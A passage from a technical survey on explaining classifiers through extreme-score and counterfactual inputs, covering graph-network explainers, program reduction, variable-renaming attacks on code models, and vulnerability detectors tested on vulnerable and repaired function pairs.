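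With several classes, even the logit can mislead. Gaines, Zhu and Bi (2025), in *Explaining Graph Neural Networks with mixed-integer programming*, trained a network to distinguish stars, in which one central node is joined to all the others, from wheels, in which the outer nodes also form a ring. The training graph with the highest wheel logit was a star. The network classified it correctly, because its star logit was higher still. Gaines and colleagues therefore maximise the margin:

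margin = logit of the target class − highest logit of any other class

With two classes, the score is the sigmoid of the margin, so the margin serves the same purpose as a single logit. Subtracting the average of the other logits would be unreliable. If the target's logit is 2 and the others are 4 and −20, the target's logit exceeds their average by 10 but is lower than the first of them.

### Greedy and evolutionary search

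The simplest procedure scores every neighbour, moves to the best one and stops when no edit helps. On the toy classifier, this greedy search goes from no loops to four in four edits. It fails when a feature needs several edits, none of which helps alone. For the triangle detector with score sigmoid(8abc − 4), flipping one edge of an empty graph leaves the logit at −4, so the search stops at once. Restarting from random graphs solves this small case, because four of the eight possible graphs are the triangle or one edge away from it.

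Evolutionary search keeps many programs at a time and combines them. This version works on syntax trees:

```
def evolve(logit, size, rounds, k, p_cross, elite, max_nodes):
    population = [random_program() for i in range(size)]
    for r in range(rounds):
        population.sort(key=logit, reverse=True)
        children = population[:elite]
        while len(children) < size:
            child = tournament(population, k)
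            if random() < p_cross:
                child = crossover(child, tournament(population, k))
            else:
                child = mutate(child)
            if nodes(child) <= max_nodes and compiles(child):
                children.append(child)
        population = children
    return max(population, key=logit)
```

The function `tournament` draws k programs at random and returns the one with the highest logit. `mutate` regrows a random subtree from the grammar. `crossover` replaces a subtree of one program with a subtree of the same kind from another. For example, replacing the second half of "loop loop step step" with the second half of "step step loop loop" gives a program with four loops and raises the logit from 1 to 5 in one move.

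| Parameter | What it does |
|---|---|
| `size` | Sets the number of programs in each round. More programs keep more variety but need more runs of the classifier. |
| `rounds` | Sets how long the search lasts. With 200 programs and 50 rounds, it takes about 10,000 runs. |
| `k` | Controls how strongly the search favours high logits. A parent comes from the better half of the population 75% of the time if k is 2 and 97% of the time if k is 5. |
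| `p_cross` | Sets how often the search combines two programs instead of mutating one. |
| `elite` | Copies the best few programs unchanged, so the highest logit never falls. |
| `max_nodes` | Limits program size. Without a limit, the toy classifier's logit has no maximum. |

A large k speeds up the search, but the population soon consists of near-copies of one program. An archive like SETBVE's prevents this if each cell keeps the highest-logit program of its kind found so far. For a malware detector, the cells could group programs by length and by whether they open a network connection. The search would then return the most malicious-looking program found of each kind, including kinds that a single climb would have dropped early.

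### Generators and exact solutions

Another approach is to train a second network to produce high-scoring inputs. *XGNN* (2020) does this for graphs with reinforcement learning, rewarding the generator for raising the target class's score. On a dataset that separates graphs with cycles from graphs without them, all of its "cyclic" examples contained a cycle and none of its "acyclic" examples did. The generated graphs were also much smaller than the real ones, which average 28 nodes, and scored higher. With only three nodes, the best score for "cyclic" was 0.7544. Because all nodes in this dataset are alike, there are only four graphs of that size, so scoring all four is enough to check such a maximum.

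Wang and Shen couldn't reproduce XGNN's results on the same dataset. Gaines and colleagues found that its "acyclic" graphs often contained many cycles. With the default settings, the generator sometimes learned to stop after placing one node, so they had to raise the reward for adding edges.

Gaines and colleagues' own method, MIPExplainer, solves the maximisation exactly. It writes each layer of the network as a set of constraints, with every edge restricted to 0 or 1. It then lets the edges take fractional values, which makes the problem much easier. The best fractional margin is at least as high as the margin of any real graph, so it is an upper bound. The method picks an edge with a fractional value and splits the problem in two, with the edge absent in one half and present in the other. It discards a half if its bound is no higher than the margin of a graph already found. When nothing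 remains to split, the best graph found is provably the best of its size.

The same solver can search for boundary graphs if we require two classes' logits to be nearly equal. Unlike GNNBoundary, it can also prove that no graph of a given size meets this condition.

The guarantee takes a lot of computing time. The networks in these experiments had fewer than 6,000 parameters, and the graphs had five to eight nodes. Finding the best "acyclic" graph took about 5 seconds for five nodes and 144 seconds for eight. For molecules, two hours was rarely enough to prove that the best one had been found.

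Gaines and colleagues ran each method five times and measured how many edits separated the resulting graphs, on average:

| Class | MIPExplainer | GNNInterpreter | XGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs with cycles | 0.0 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Molecules that cause mutations | 0.0 | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Molecules active against lung tumour cells | 8.2 | 7.6 | 7.4 |

Eight edits is a lot for a graph with at most eight nodes, so a single graph from GNNInterpreter or XGNN depends heavily on chance. MIPExplainer was consistent except on the last dataset, where the network was largest and the method ran out of time.

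MIPExplainer's graphs were consistent but unrealistic. For the class "cyclic", it always returned a complete graph, in which every node is joined to every other. For molecules that cause mutations, it returned a complete graph of carbon atoms. Carbon forms four bonds, but each atom in a complete graph of eight would have seven neighbours. We can't blame such graphs on a weak search, since improving the search only brings us closer to them.

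### What the highest-scoring graphs contain

Wang and Shen's GNNInterpreter relaxes edges in the same way as GNNBoundary. It maximises the target class's logit plus a term that is higher for graphs whose embeddings are similar to the class's average embedding in the training data. For the class of molecules that cause mutations, 1,000 generated graphs had an average score of 1.000. Some other classes had lower averages, such as 0.742 for "lollipops", which are cliques with a tail.

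One of the mutagenic graphs with a score of 1 contains five NO₂ groups, which are known to be associated with mutations. These groups alone have 15 atoms, while the molecules in the dataset average 18. In another dataset, where the label depends on the colour of a cycle's edges, the graph for the "red cyclic" class contains several red cycles. Wang and Shen conclude that the network is more confident when a feature occurs more often.

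The toy classifier behaves the same way, and so will any network that adds up evidence. An extreme-score input therefore exaggerates the features that count in a class's favour. It can show which features these are, but not how many copies are enough. XGNN's example for the same class had only one NO₂ group, and its graphs for that class still averaged 0.986, so five groups are probably far more than the network needs.

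Extreme-score graphs can also reveal mistakes. Wang and Shen's graph for House-X scored 1 but didn't contain the House-X pattern. From its structure, they guessed that the network was using a rule about how many neighbours the nodes of each colour had. They then drew eight false patterns that satisfied the rule and attached each to 5,000 graphs. The network labelled between 55% and 88% of these graphs House-X, depending on the pattern, although its test accuracy was 99.6%. The guess was useful but incomplete, because the network correctly labelled the remaining graphs, which also satisfied the rule.

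### Why one example isn't enough

In *GNNAnatomy*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) object to explaining a class by its highest-scoring graph. That graph may leave out patterns the network has only partly learned, because those patterns produce lower scores. A class may also contain several kinds of graph, which no single example can represent.

Suppose one pattern gives a logit of 6, another gives a logit of 1, and 30% of the class has only the second. The second pattern alone gives a score of 0.73, which is enough for the label, but including it doesn't help a search for the maximum score unless it adds to the first pattern's logit. Sampling at a target score of 0.73 could find it.

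Lu and colleagues' evidence that one class can contain several kinds of graph comes from 2,000 Reddit threads, in which nodes are users and edges are replies. The network labels each thread as a discussion or as questions and answers. One group of discussions branches heavily, while another has a few central users and little branching, so it looks more like question-and-answer threads. An example that showed only branching would misrepresent the second group.

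To find out what the network uses, Lu and colleagues count 29 kinds of small connected subgraph in each thread and train a simple linear model to predict the network's scores from these counts. The subgraph that best separates the classes differs between the two groups. This supports the objection, though they selected the groups by eye from a plot. The objection about partly learned patterns is supported more by argument than by a direct test.

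Lu and colleagues also criticise GNNInterpreter because its graphs for wheels and grids don't look like real wheels and grids. Wang and Shen had noticed the same mismatch and took it as a sign that their network had learned the wrong rule. We can't tell from the comparison whether the mismatch comes from GNNInterpreter or from the network it explains, because Lu and colleagues compared explanations of a network they trained themselves with the graphs Wang and Shen had published for a different network.

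The linear model can only use subgraphs that occur in real data, so its explanations are realistic but can't reveal that the network responds strongly to something absent from the dataset. They can still expose shortcuts within the data. In one dataset, graphs in one class contain a five-node ring, and graphs in the other contain a house, which is the same ring with one extra edge. Lu and colleagues found that a triangle alone was enough to identify a house, so the network might mislabel any new graph that contains a triangle.

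### Shrinking a real program

We can also start with a real program that already has the label and delete whatever the classifier doesn't need. Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021), in *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification*, adapt delta debugging for this. Zeller used it to isolate one harmful change among thousands, and here it isolates the tokens that preserve a prediction:

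1. Split the program into n parts, starting with n = 2.
2. If one part alone gets the original prediction, keep only that part and return to n = 2.
3. Otherwise, look for a part that can be deleted without changing the prediction. Delete it and continue with the rest.
4. If no part can go, double n. Stop when the parts are single tokens and none of them can go.

In the toy program "step loop loop loop", each statement is a token, and the classifier scores shorter programs by the same formula. The first half has one loop and scores 0.269, while the second half has two and scores 0.731, so the search keeps the second half. Deleting either remaining loop would change the label, so the search stops.

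Any two of the three loops would have been enough for the prediction, and which two remain depends on where the search deletes tokens. The deleted loop had also raised the score. The remaining tokens are therefore sufficient for the prediction, but we can't conclude that the classifier ignored the deleted ones.

The score fell from 0.953 to 0.731, and the final program is one deletion away from the other label. Shrinking a program this way therefore moves it towards the boundary. To keep the score extreme, we can accept a deletion only if the score stays above 0.95. The toy program would then lose its "step" and keep all three loops.

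Rabin and colleagues tested four networks. Two predict the name of a Java method from its body, and two look for places in Python code where the programmer used the wrong variable.

| Network | Task | Average share of tokens removed |
|---|---|---|
| Code2Vec | Method names | 62% |
| Code2Seq | Method names | 61% |
| RNN | Wrong variables | 94% |
| Transformer | Wrong variables | 89% |

The two tasks aren't directly comparable. Only the Java programs had to remain syntactically valid, and the Python percentages leave out the variable names, which the method wasn't allowed to delete.

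In one example, Code2Vec predicts the name `onCreate` for an Android app method that calls `super.onCreate` and then sets up the screen. Shortening `super` to `s` and removing most of the Android-specific code only lowered the score from 1.0 to 0.99. Further deletions brought it down to 0.46 and then back up to 0.86. The final version, whose body contains only `s.onCreate();`, scores 0.79. A programmer might infer the name from the call to the parent class or from the Android code, but the word `onCreate` in the body was enough for Code2Vec.

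Inputs with wrong predictions shrank by 65% on average, about as much as inputs with correct predictions (63%). A short remaining input therefore doesn't indicate that the network has found the right evidence.

### Deleting branches instead of tokens

When delta debugging deletes arbitrary tokens, most of the resulting Java programs are invalid. *Syntax-Guided Program Reduction for Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models* (Rabin, Hussain and Alipour, 2022) instead uses an approach that deletes whole subtrees where the grammar allows it. The paper compares the two approaches on 350 Java methods, using Code2Vec and Code2Seq.

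| | Delta debugging | Syntax-guided reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Valid programs among those tried | About 10% | 100% |
| Reduction steps for long methods | More than 50 | About 5 |
| Time for long methods | About 17 minutes | 8 minutes |

Syntax-guided reduction also removed about 20% more tokens on average. To see what a network associates with a name, Rabin and colleagues listed the tokens that remained in at least half of the shrunken methods with that name. For `main`, Code2Seq's list was `void`, `String` and `args`. For `hashCode`, it included `int`, `result` and `prime`, which Java programmers typically use in that method. For `init`, the list contained only `void`, and for `get` it was empty.

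Some of these tokens may have survived because of the grammar. A Java method must have a return type, so shrinking can't delete `void` even if the token doesn't affect the network's prediction. To check this, we could shrink the same programs with the prediction test switched off, which would leave only the tokens that the grammar requires.

The result also depends on the unit of deletion. In one `main` method, deleting characters left the identifier `Main` in the body, deleting tokens left the argument `args`, and deleting subtrees left the method's signature. Rabin and colleagues treat these as multiple explanations of one prediction. The results are consistent with a network for which any of several cues is enough, as in the toy program with three loops.

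Renaming variables in the original programs gives better evidence that the surviving tokens matter. For Code2Seq with syntax-guided reduction, Rabin and colleagues tried 658 renamings, of which 93 changed the prediction. The 211 renamings that involved variables from the lists of common survivors accounted for 80 of those 93 changes. In the shrunken programs, 65% of renamings changed the prediction, which is less surprising because shrinking removes other cues that could have preserved the prediction.

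One objection is that the remnants are unlike anything in the training data. Nobody writes a method whose body is just `s.onCreate();`, with `s` undefined. The network still has to predict a name, so it may rely on the one familiar word, even though it might also use the Android code in the full method. Syntax-guided reduction only partly addresses this problem, because a grammatical program can still be very strange.

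These four networks are also small by current standards, and each learned a single task. The 2021 study suggests that training on many tasks might discourage such shortcuts. Current code models learn many tasks, so we shouldn't assume they would tolerate the same deletions. Repeating the experiment on one of them would be straightforward, because the method needs only the model's predictions and involved testing about 240 to 350 versions of each program.

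### Penalising implausible inputs

Like the gibberish images that receive the same logits as real digits, complete carbon graphs and mangled Java are poor guides to how a network treats realistic inputs. The usual remedy is to add a prior to the objective:

objective(x) = logit(x) + λ × log prior(x)

The prior can be a grammar or a language model, as in sampling, and λ sets the weight given to plausibility. XGNN instead uses hand-written rules, such as limits on the number of bonds an atom can form, and GNNInterpreter uses its similarity term. When Wang and Shen removed that term, the graphs generated for the mutagenic class reached much higher logits but no longer contained NO₂ groups.

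Wang and Shen see this as a reason to keep the term, because graphs generated without it give little insight into how the network treats real molecules. But the network does give those graphs higher logits, so someone who wants to know how it could be fooled would be more interested in them.

Suppose a malware detector gives a logit of 6 to a program that steals passwords and a logit of 9 to a harmless program that contains an odd string. Their log priors are −10 and −20, respectively.

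| λ | Password stealer | Odd string |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −1 |

With λ at 0.5, the penalty keeps the search from returning the odd string, which is the kind of shortcut we wanted to find. The search returns the password stealer instead, so the detector seems to have learned something sensible.

Gaines and colleagues argue that we can't tune such a weight without already knowing what the network has learned. Trying many weights and choosing the result that looks best makes us more likely to accept a false explanation. They use no penalty, but note that their solver can enforce firm rules, such as a limit on each atom's bonds. A limit of four bonds per carbon atom would exclude the complete graph of eight carbon atoms, with no weight to tune. A rule that programs must compile would similarly exclude broken code, but it would still allow the odd string.

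If we have no firm rule for which inputs are plausible, we can run the search at several values of λ and report all the results. In the example, the result changes from the odd string to the password stealer at λ = 0.3, and we can use such a change to decide which input to examine next.

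## Explaining source-code classifiers with edited programs

Suppose a vulnerability detector gives two versions of a function different labels. Whether this is a mistake depends on the edit between them. If we only renamed a variable, the correct label is the same for both, so the detector must be wrong about one of them. If the edit repaired a security flaw, the label should change, and a detector that gives both versions the same label is wrong. A full test therefore has two sides:

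| Edit | Correct response | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Preserves behaviour, such as renaming a variable | The label stays the same | The label changes |
| Repairs a vulnerability | The label changes from "vulnerable" to "safe" | The label stays the same, or changes the other way |

*Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2023) used both kinds of edit and collected a dataset of vulnerable functions with their repaired versions. According to a summary in *Mitigating fix reversal* by Bian, Li and colleagues (2026), behaviour-preserving edits substantially reduced the detectors' accuracy, and the detectors had difficulty telling vulnerable functions from their repaired versions.

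### Replacing tokens until the label changes

A counterfactual is an edited input that receives a different label. Cito, Murali and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code*, add two conditions: the correct label must change too, and the edited code must look natural. They explained three networks at Facebook, which label proposed code changes instead of whole functions. The networks predict:

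- whether the change will slow the software down
- whether the developer's test plan should include a screenshot
- whether the change could spread tainted data, such as unchecked input from a user.

To find plausible replacements, the method hides a token and asks a masked language model to fill the gap. Such a model uses the code on both sides of the gap. The search then works like this:

1. Hide one token and try each suggested replacement. If the token is a name, replace it everywhere it occurs.
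2. If a replacement changes the label, save it as an explanation.
3. If none does, keep the token as a candidate. Take the most promising candidate so far, hide one more token along with it, and try again.
4. Stop after a fixed number of rounds.

In one example, a developer replaces a call to the optimised `genStoreHandle` with a call to the general-purpose `genHandle`, and the network predicts a slowdown. The network wouldn't predict one if the new call were `genSimple`, so the developer knows to look at that call and can ignore the rest of the change. Replacing the function's return value with `await 5` might also remove the warning, but the resulting code would be nonsense and wouldn't help the developer find the cause.

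The search can't check whether an edit has changed the correct label. Cito and colleagues argue that it usually has if the network is accurate. This is doubtful, because the search looks for edits that change the network's label, and these include edits the network gets wrong. Suppose there are 200 plausible edits, 4 of which prevent the slowdown, and the network labels 95% of the edited programs correctly. Its label will change for roughly all 4 fixes and 10 of the other 196 edits, so most of the explanations will be wrong.

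Cito and colleagues use such mistakes by treating an explanation that makes no sense to a developer as a hint that the original prediction was wrong. But only one of the two predictions has to be wrong, and it could be the one for the edited program.

The hint seemed to work in a small trial. Three engineers and researchers looked at 30 predictions with their explanations, 20 about slowdowns and 10 about screenshots. They found the explanations useful in 25 cases and correctly judged whether the prediction was right in 26. The trial had no comparison group without explanations, so we don't know how much the explanations helped them judge the predictions.

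For the tainted-data network, experts had already recorded their reasons for the labels. Cito and colleagues sampled 30 changes and kept the 11 that had an explanation of at most five tokens. In 10 of the 11, at least one of the top five explanations shared half or more of its tokens with the expert's reason. An older method that deletes tokens instead of replacing them found no explanation for 4 of the 11. The agreement with experts is encouraging, but it was measured on only about a third of the original sample and allowed five attempts per change.

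### Renaming variables

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*, change nothing but names. Their sampler, MHM, uses Metropolis-Hastings. Each step picks a variable or function defined in the program, picks a random new name and renames every occurrence. If y is the correct label, the sampler accepts the new version x′ with probability

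min(1, (1 − score_y(x′)) / (1 − score_y(x)))

where score_y is the score for that label. A program's weight is therefore 1 − score_y, and a renaming that lowers the score from 0.99 to 0.96 quadruples it.

MHM was tested on networks that read a C or C++ program and identify which of 104 programming exercises it solves. For each network, testing started from 1,000 programs that the network classified correctly.

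| Network | Test accuracy | Programs whose label MHM changed |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 92.9% | 71.3% |
| ASTNN, which reads syntax trees | 98.2% | 92.1% |

The more accurate network was easier to mislead, so accuracy on ordinary programs is a poor guide to how much a network relies on names. A rival method designed for English sentences changed the LSTM's label for 92.5% of programs, but only 11.1% of the resulting programs were valid.

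In one program, renaming `sushu` to `maxindex` changed the predicted label. *Sushu* is Chinese for "prime number", so the name is a good clue to which exercise the program solves. But renaming it didn't change what the program does, and the correct label stayed the same. When Zhang and colleagues added 2,000 renamed programs to the training data, MHM's success rates fell to 46.4% and 54.7%, with little change in test accuracy. The retrained networks relied on names less than before, but still heavily.

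MHM renamed `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler` in one function. Yang and colleagues objected to such names in 2022. A detector that changes a function's label because of such a name may only be bad at handling strange names, which matters little for ordinary code. Yang and colleagues' method, ALERT, takes candidate names from a masked language model and keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the original's. It changed the label of the same function by renaming `buffer` to `queue`.

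ALERT's success rates show how often plausible names are enough to change a classifier's prediction. GraphCodeBERT is related to CodeBERT but also takes as input how data flows between variables.

| Task | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Finding vulnerabilities | 53.6% | 77.0% |
| Detecting programs that do the same job | 27.8% | 8.0% |
| Identifying the author | 35.8% | 61.5% |

The objection is therefore right about individual examples, but the detectors are still flawed, because ordinary names also change their labels. The result in the last row is less of a problem, since names are fair evidence of authorship.

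Du and colleagues later compared five attack methods. Names predicted from the surrounding code produced the most natural programs, and random names produced the least natural. The method that changed the most labels usually needed the most runs of the classifier. Renaming variables was most effective inside `for` and `if` statements.

### Pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions

When programmers fix a security flaw, the project's history keeps the function from before and after the fix. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, showed such pairs to 68 language models, one function at a time, and asked whether each function was vulnerable. Four of the models gave these results on 1,000 pairs:

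| Model | Both right | Both called vulnerable | Both called safe | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% |

The usual measure for detectors, F1, hides this failure. It combines missed vulnerabilities and false alarms into one score, where 1 is perfect. GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 of these four, 0.672, but a detector that calls everything vulnerable would get 0.667.

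Labeling each function by coin toss would get 25% of pairs right, more than 65 of the 68 models did. It would also reverse 25% of pairs, whereas most of the models' failures come from giving both versions the same answer. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the percentage of reversed pairs from the percentage of correct ones. Coin tossing then scores 0 and Grok 4.3 scores 21.7 points, so Grok's answers do change in response to repairs, though not often. For 37 of the 68 models, the difference was indistinguishable from 0. The strongest models of late 2026 weren't in the study and may do better.

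Some functions are vulnerable only because of how other code calls them, and some labels in these datasets are wrong, so giving both versions the same label doesn't always reflect a weakness in the model. But the functions contain usable information. For six open models, Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a linear classifier on each model's internal values. It ranked the vulnerable version as more dangerous in 81–82% of pairs, compared with 50–57% for the models' own answers. Its signal follows the code that repairs add, so it may detect added checks without detecting the vulnerability.

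In *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026) studied where detectors become unreliable. They collected 8,065 pairs with flaws in how programs handle memory and other resources, and trained CodeBERT on most of them. For each test function, they measured the distance from its embedding to the nearest one in the training data. CodeBERT was right 83.4% of the time on the closest tenth of test functions but 47.9% of the time on the farthest tenth, about the same as guessing.

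False alarms on repaired functions followed a similar pattern, rising from 9.4% to 58.8% as the functions' embeddings got closer to those of vulnerable training functions. These are averages over large groups, and distance only weakly predicts whether a single prediction is wrong. A randomly chosen wrong prediction is farther from the training data than a randomly chosen right one only 59% of the time.

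These results give some support to the naturalness objection, because they suggest that a label is less reliable when the code is unlike anything in the training data. But all the test functions came from real code, so the study doesn't show how fast reliability falls when we edit a function artificially.

CodeBERT got both versions right in 39.5% of familiar pairs but only 18.9% of pairs from new projects. Ievtushenko and colleagues point out that 18.9% is worse than tossing a coin and conclude that the network systematically misclassifies repairs. The accuracy figures suggest a milder reading. When every function belongs to a pair,

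accuracy = 1/2 + (share of pairs correct − share reversed) / 2

Accuracy on new projects was 51.7%, so the share of pairs labelled correctly was 3.4 percentage points higher than the share with both labels reversed (18.9% against 15.5%). In the other 66% or so, both versions got the same label. As with the language models, the most common failure was not responding to the repair.

### Detectors that prefer the vulnerable version

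Bian and colleagues found that repairing a function often raises its vulnerability score. They trained four networks on PrimeVul, a dataset of C and C++ functions, and tested them on 564 pairs, each containing a vulnerable function and its repaired version. The vulnerable version scored higher in 41.9% to 45.6% of pairs, depending on the network, whereas guessing would give 50%. When the repair lengthened the function by more than 15%, the range was 19.2% to 31.9%.

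The probable cause is length. In the training data, only 0.27% of the shortest fifth of functions are vulnerable, compared with 9.38% of the longest fifth. Length therefore helps to distinguish unrelated functions. In a random pairing of a vulnerable function with a safe one, the vulnerable one is longer about 81% of the time, and CodeBERT scores it higher about 84% of the time. But a repair usually adds checks, which made the function longer in 81.1% of the training pairs, so choosing the longer function in a pair as the vulnerable one is usually wrong.

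To test this explanation, Bian and colleagues took 133 pairs in which the repaired version was longer and inserted comments into the vulnerable version. The comments came from unrelated functions and didn't mention checks or errors. The table shows how often the vulnerable version scored higher.

| Comments added | CodeBERT | UniXcoder | GraphCodeBERT | CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 28% | 22% | 19% |
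| To the vulnerable version, until the lengths match | 83% | 49% | 56% | 77% |
| To the vulnerable version, twice as many | 91% | 59% | 70% | 89% |
| The same comments to both versions | 20% | 33% | 30% | 23% |

Adding the same comments to both versions barely helped, so the difference in length matters more than the presence of comments. The kind of filler also matters, since CodeBERT scored the vulnerable version higher in just 28% of equal-length pairs when the comments contained only hyphens. Length therefore explains much, but not all, of the results for these pairs.

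The training data can prevent the reversal. On another dataset, BigVul, CodeBERT scored the vulnerable version higher in 60.2% of pairs. Nearly all the vulnerable functions in BigVul's training data came with their repaired versions, labelled safe. When Bian and colleagues removed the repaired versions and retrained the network, the figure fell to 47.8%. When they also made vulnerability rise more steeply with length, it fell to 45.3%.

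Some detectors do respond correctly to small repairs. *PatchCon* (2026) describes a function whose score fell from 0.743 to 0.264 when a repair added the condition `|| set->dead`, which stops the code from using an object that is no longer valid. This one condition moved the score across the decision boundary at 0.5, as we'd hope with a vulnerability detector. It is a chosen example, though, and the same case study includes a pair on which the detector failed.

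### One function, both tests

One of Bian and colleagues' examples is a function from the operating system SerenityOS that reads ZIP files. This simplified version has the same mistakes:

```
bool read_entry(Entry *e, const uint8_t *buf, size_t len) {
    if (len < 26) return false;
    e->name_len = buf[26] | buf[27] << 8;
    e->extra_len = buf[28] | buf[29] << 8;
    e->data = buf + 30 + e->name_len + e->extra_len;
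    return true;
}
```

An entry starts with a 4-byte signature and 26 bytes of other fields. The length check forgets the signature, so a buffer of 26 bytes passes and the function then reads past its end. The function also never checks that the file name and the extra field fit in the buffer. To repair it, we change the first check to `len < 30` and add a line before the one that sets `e->data`:

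```
    if (len < 30 + e->name_len + e->extra_len) return false;
```

For the behaviour-preserving test, Bian and colleagues left the real function unrepaired and inserted comments with as many tokens as the code that the repair added. CodeBERT gave the three versions these labels:

| Version | Correct label | CodeBERT's label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Vulnerable | Safe |
| Original with comments | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
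| Repaired | Safe | Vulnerable |

CodeBERT fails both tests because the comments changed its label when they shouldn't have and the repair changed it in the wrong direction. We'd record the repair as a success if we only counted label changes, and we'd think CodeBERT had found the flaw if we looked only at the version with comments.

We can narrow this down by adding the comments a few tokens at a time and bisecting until we find two versions that differ by a single comment token but receive different labels. The boundary here is the detector's alarm threshold, which needn't be 0.5. Bian and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on a separate set of functions.

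### Training on edited pairs

If detectors fail because they rarely have to tell similar functions apart, training on pairs should help. Bian and colleagues' own detector, CFVul, adds a penalty for each training pair:

penalty = log(1 + exp(z(repaired) − z(vulnerable)))

where z is the logit for "vulnerable". The penalty is 0.31 if the vulnerable version's logit is higher by 1, and 1.31 if the repaired version's is. CFVul also receives the function's length as a separate input, and averages its score over 32 standard lengths instead of using the real one. Finally, it reads the whole function in overlapping pieces. The original CodeBERT reads only the first 510 tokens, so if a repair comes later than that, the two versions look identical to it.

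CFVul scored the vulnerable version higher in 59.4% of the PrimeVul test pairs, compared with 41.9% for CodeBERT. Its F1 was lower, at 0.193 against CodeBERT's 0.225, partly because it no longer used a clue that works on unrelated functions. Edits that preserve a program's behaviour also still change its scores. Adding comments raised its score for about 74% of the 133 functions, compared with 98% for CodeBERT.

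Real pairs of similar functions, one safe and one vulnerable, are scarce, so *VISION* (Egea, Halder and Dutta, 2025) used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to write them. GPT-4o-mini made small edits to 13,778 C functions, adding a flaw to the safe ones and removing it from the vulnerable ones. All the flaws were failures to check input. Egea and colleagues then trained a graph neural network on different mixtures of original and rewritten functions.

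| Original / rewritten functions in training | Accuracy | Pairs with both right |
|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 51.8% | 4.5% |
| 90% / 10% | 86.7% | 74.1% |
| 60% / 40% | 97.8% | 93.7% |
| 50% / 50% | 96.0% | 95.8% |
| 0% / 100% | 79.9% | 41.5% |

The improvement is large, but a network could do well on this test without detecting vulnerabilities. Of the 13,778 original functions, 13,349 were safe, so GPT-4o-mini produced about 97% of the vulnerable functions in the full dataset and humans wrote about 97% of the safe ones. If the test set has similar proportions, a network that only recognised GPT-4o-mini's style could classify about 97% of the functions and pairs correctly. Egea and colleagues balanced the labels in training, but they had to repeat the few hundred vulnerable originals many times, and a network can memorise those.

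The results fit the suspicion that the network learned the difference in style between the sources, but they don't show that it did. The two networks that trained on only one source, and so couldn't learn this difference, perform worst on pairs. In one published example, the added flaw comes with a new parameter called `user_input`, which is another easy clue. Testing the trained network on repairs written by programmers would show whether it learned to recognise missing checks.

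### Staying close to real programs

Nearly all of these studies search close to real programs. They replace a few tokens, rename variables, insert comments or compare two versions of one function. This shows how a classifier treats code that people write, but not what a typical program with a score of 0.5 looks like.

MHM comes closest to sampling programs by score, but it only renames identifiers in one program, and its weights favour low scores for the correct label instead of scores near 0.5. Replacing its weight with a bell curve around 0.5, like the one in Bayes-TrEx, would make it favour names that put the program near the decision boundary. To sample programs that differ in more than their names, it would also need edits that rewrite statements, such as regrowing a subtree or having a language model write a new ending.

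Whole-program sampling would also give up the known labels that come with staying close to real code. Renaming a function doesn't change its correct label, and the project's history supplies the labels for a function before and after a repair. Somebody has to inspect a program sampled from scratch before we can call the classifier's answer a mistake.

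## Turning samples into an explanation and testing it

Inputs sampled at different scores don't explain a classifier by themselves. We need a claim about what separates them, and the claim should also hold for inputs that played no part in forming it. One procedure is:

1. Draw three sets of inputs under the same prior, with scores near 0, near 0.5 and near 1.
2. Count how often each feature occurs in each set.
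3. Use the differences to write a hypothesis that predicts the effects of particular edits.
4. Draw fresh inputs, make those edits one at a time, and compare the results with the predictions.

If the sets came from different priors, a difference between them might have nothing to do with the classifier. A stuck sampler would cause the same problem, so the checks on the walk come first. For a classifier that returns only labels, Neighbor Similarity could replace the score in step 1.

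### A feature that only looks important

Suppose the toy classifier's programs can also contain a licence comment and a line that starts a timer, neither of which affects the score. The comment appears in 90% of programs, whatever else they contain. The timer is more common in programs with more loops, because programmers tend to time slow code. It appears in 10% of programs with no loops, 30% of those with one, and so on up to 90% of those with four. Each of the four statements is still equally likely to be a step or a loop.

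The set near 0 then contains only programs with no loops, and the set near 1 contains programs with three or four. The set near 0.5 contains the programs with the closest available scores, of which 40% have one loop and 60% have two. For the last column, we take fresh programs from the middle set and add or remove the feature, leaving everything else unchanged.

| Feature | Score near 0 | Score near 0.5 | Score near 1 | Label changes after the edit |
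|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence comment | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| Timer | 10% | 42% | 74% | 0% |
| Loop as the first statement | 0% | 40% | 80% | 60% |

Comparing the three sets rules out the licence comment, which would seem the most important feature if we looked only at high-scoring programs. The comparison doesn't rule out the timer, which follows nearly the same pattern as a loop in the first position, even though the timer's pattern comes entirely from the prior. Only the edits separate the timer from the loop.

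The middle set is the best place to make these edits. In a program that scores near 1, switching the first statement turns three loops into two or four, or four into three, and none of these changes affects the label. We would have to compare logits instead, which change by 2 for the loop and by 0 for the timer.

Fresh inputs matter because we usually compare many features at once. If 1,000 irrelevant features each have a 5% chance of appearing to differ between the sets, about 50 will. The edits in step 4 would also rule out these features, but only if we choose the test inputs without looking at how the edits change their scores.

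Real edits often change more than one feature, so Bian and colleagues used comments to vary a function's length independently of whether it was repaired.

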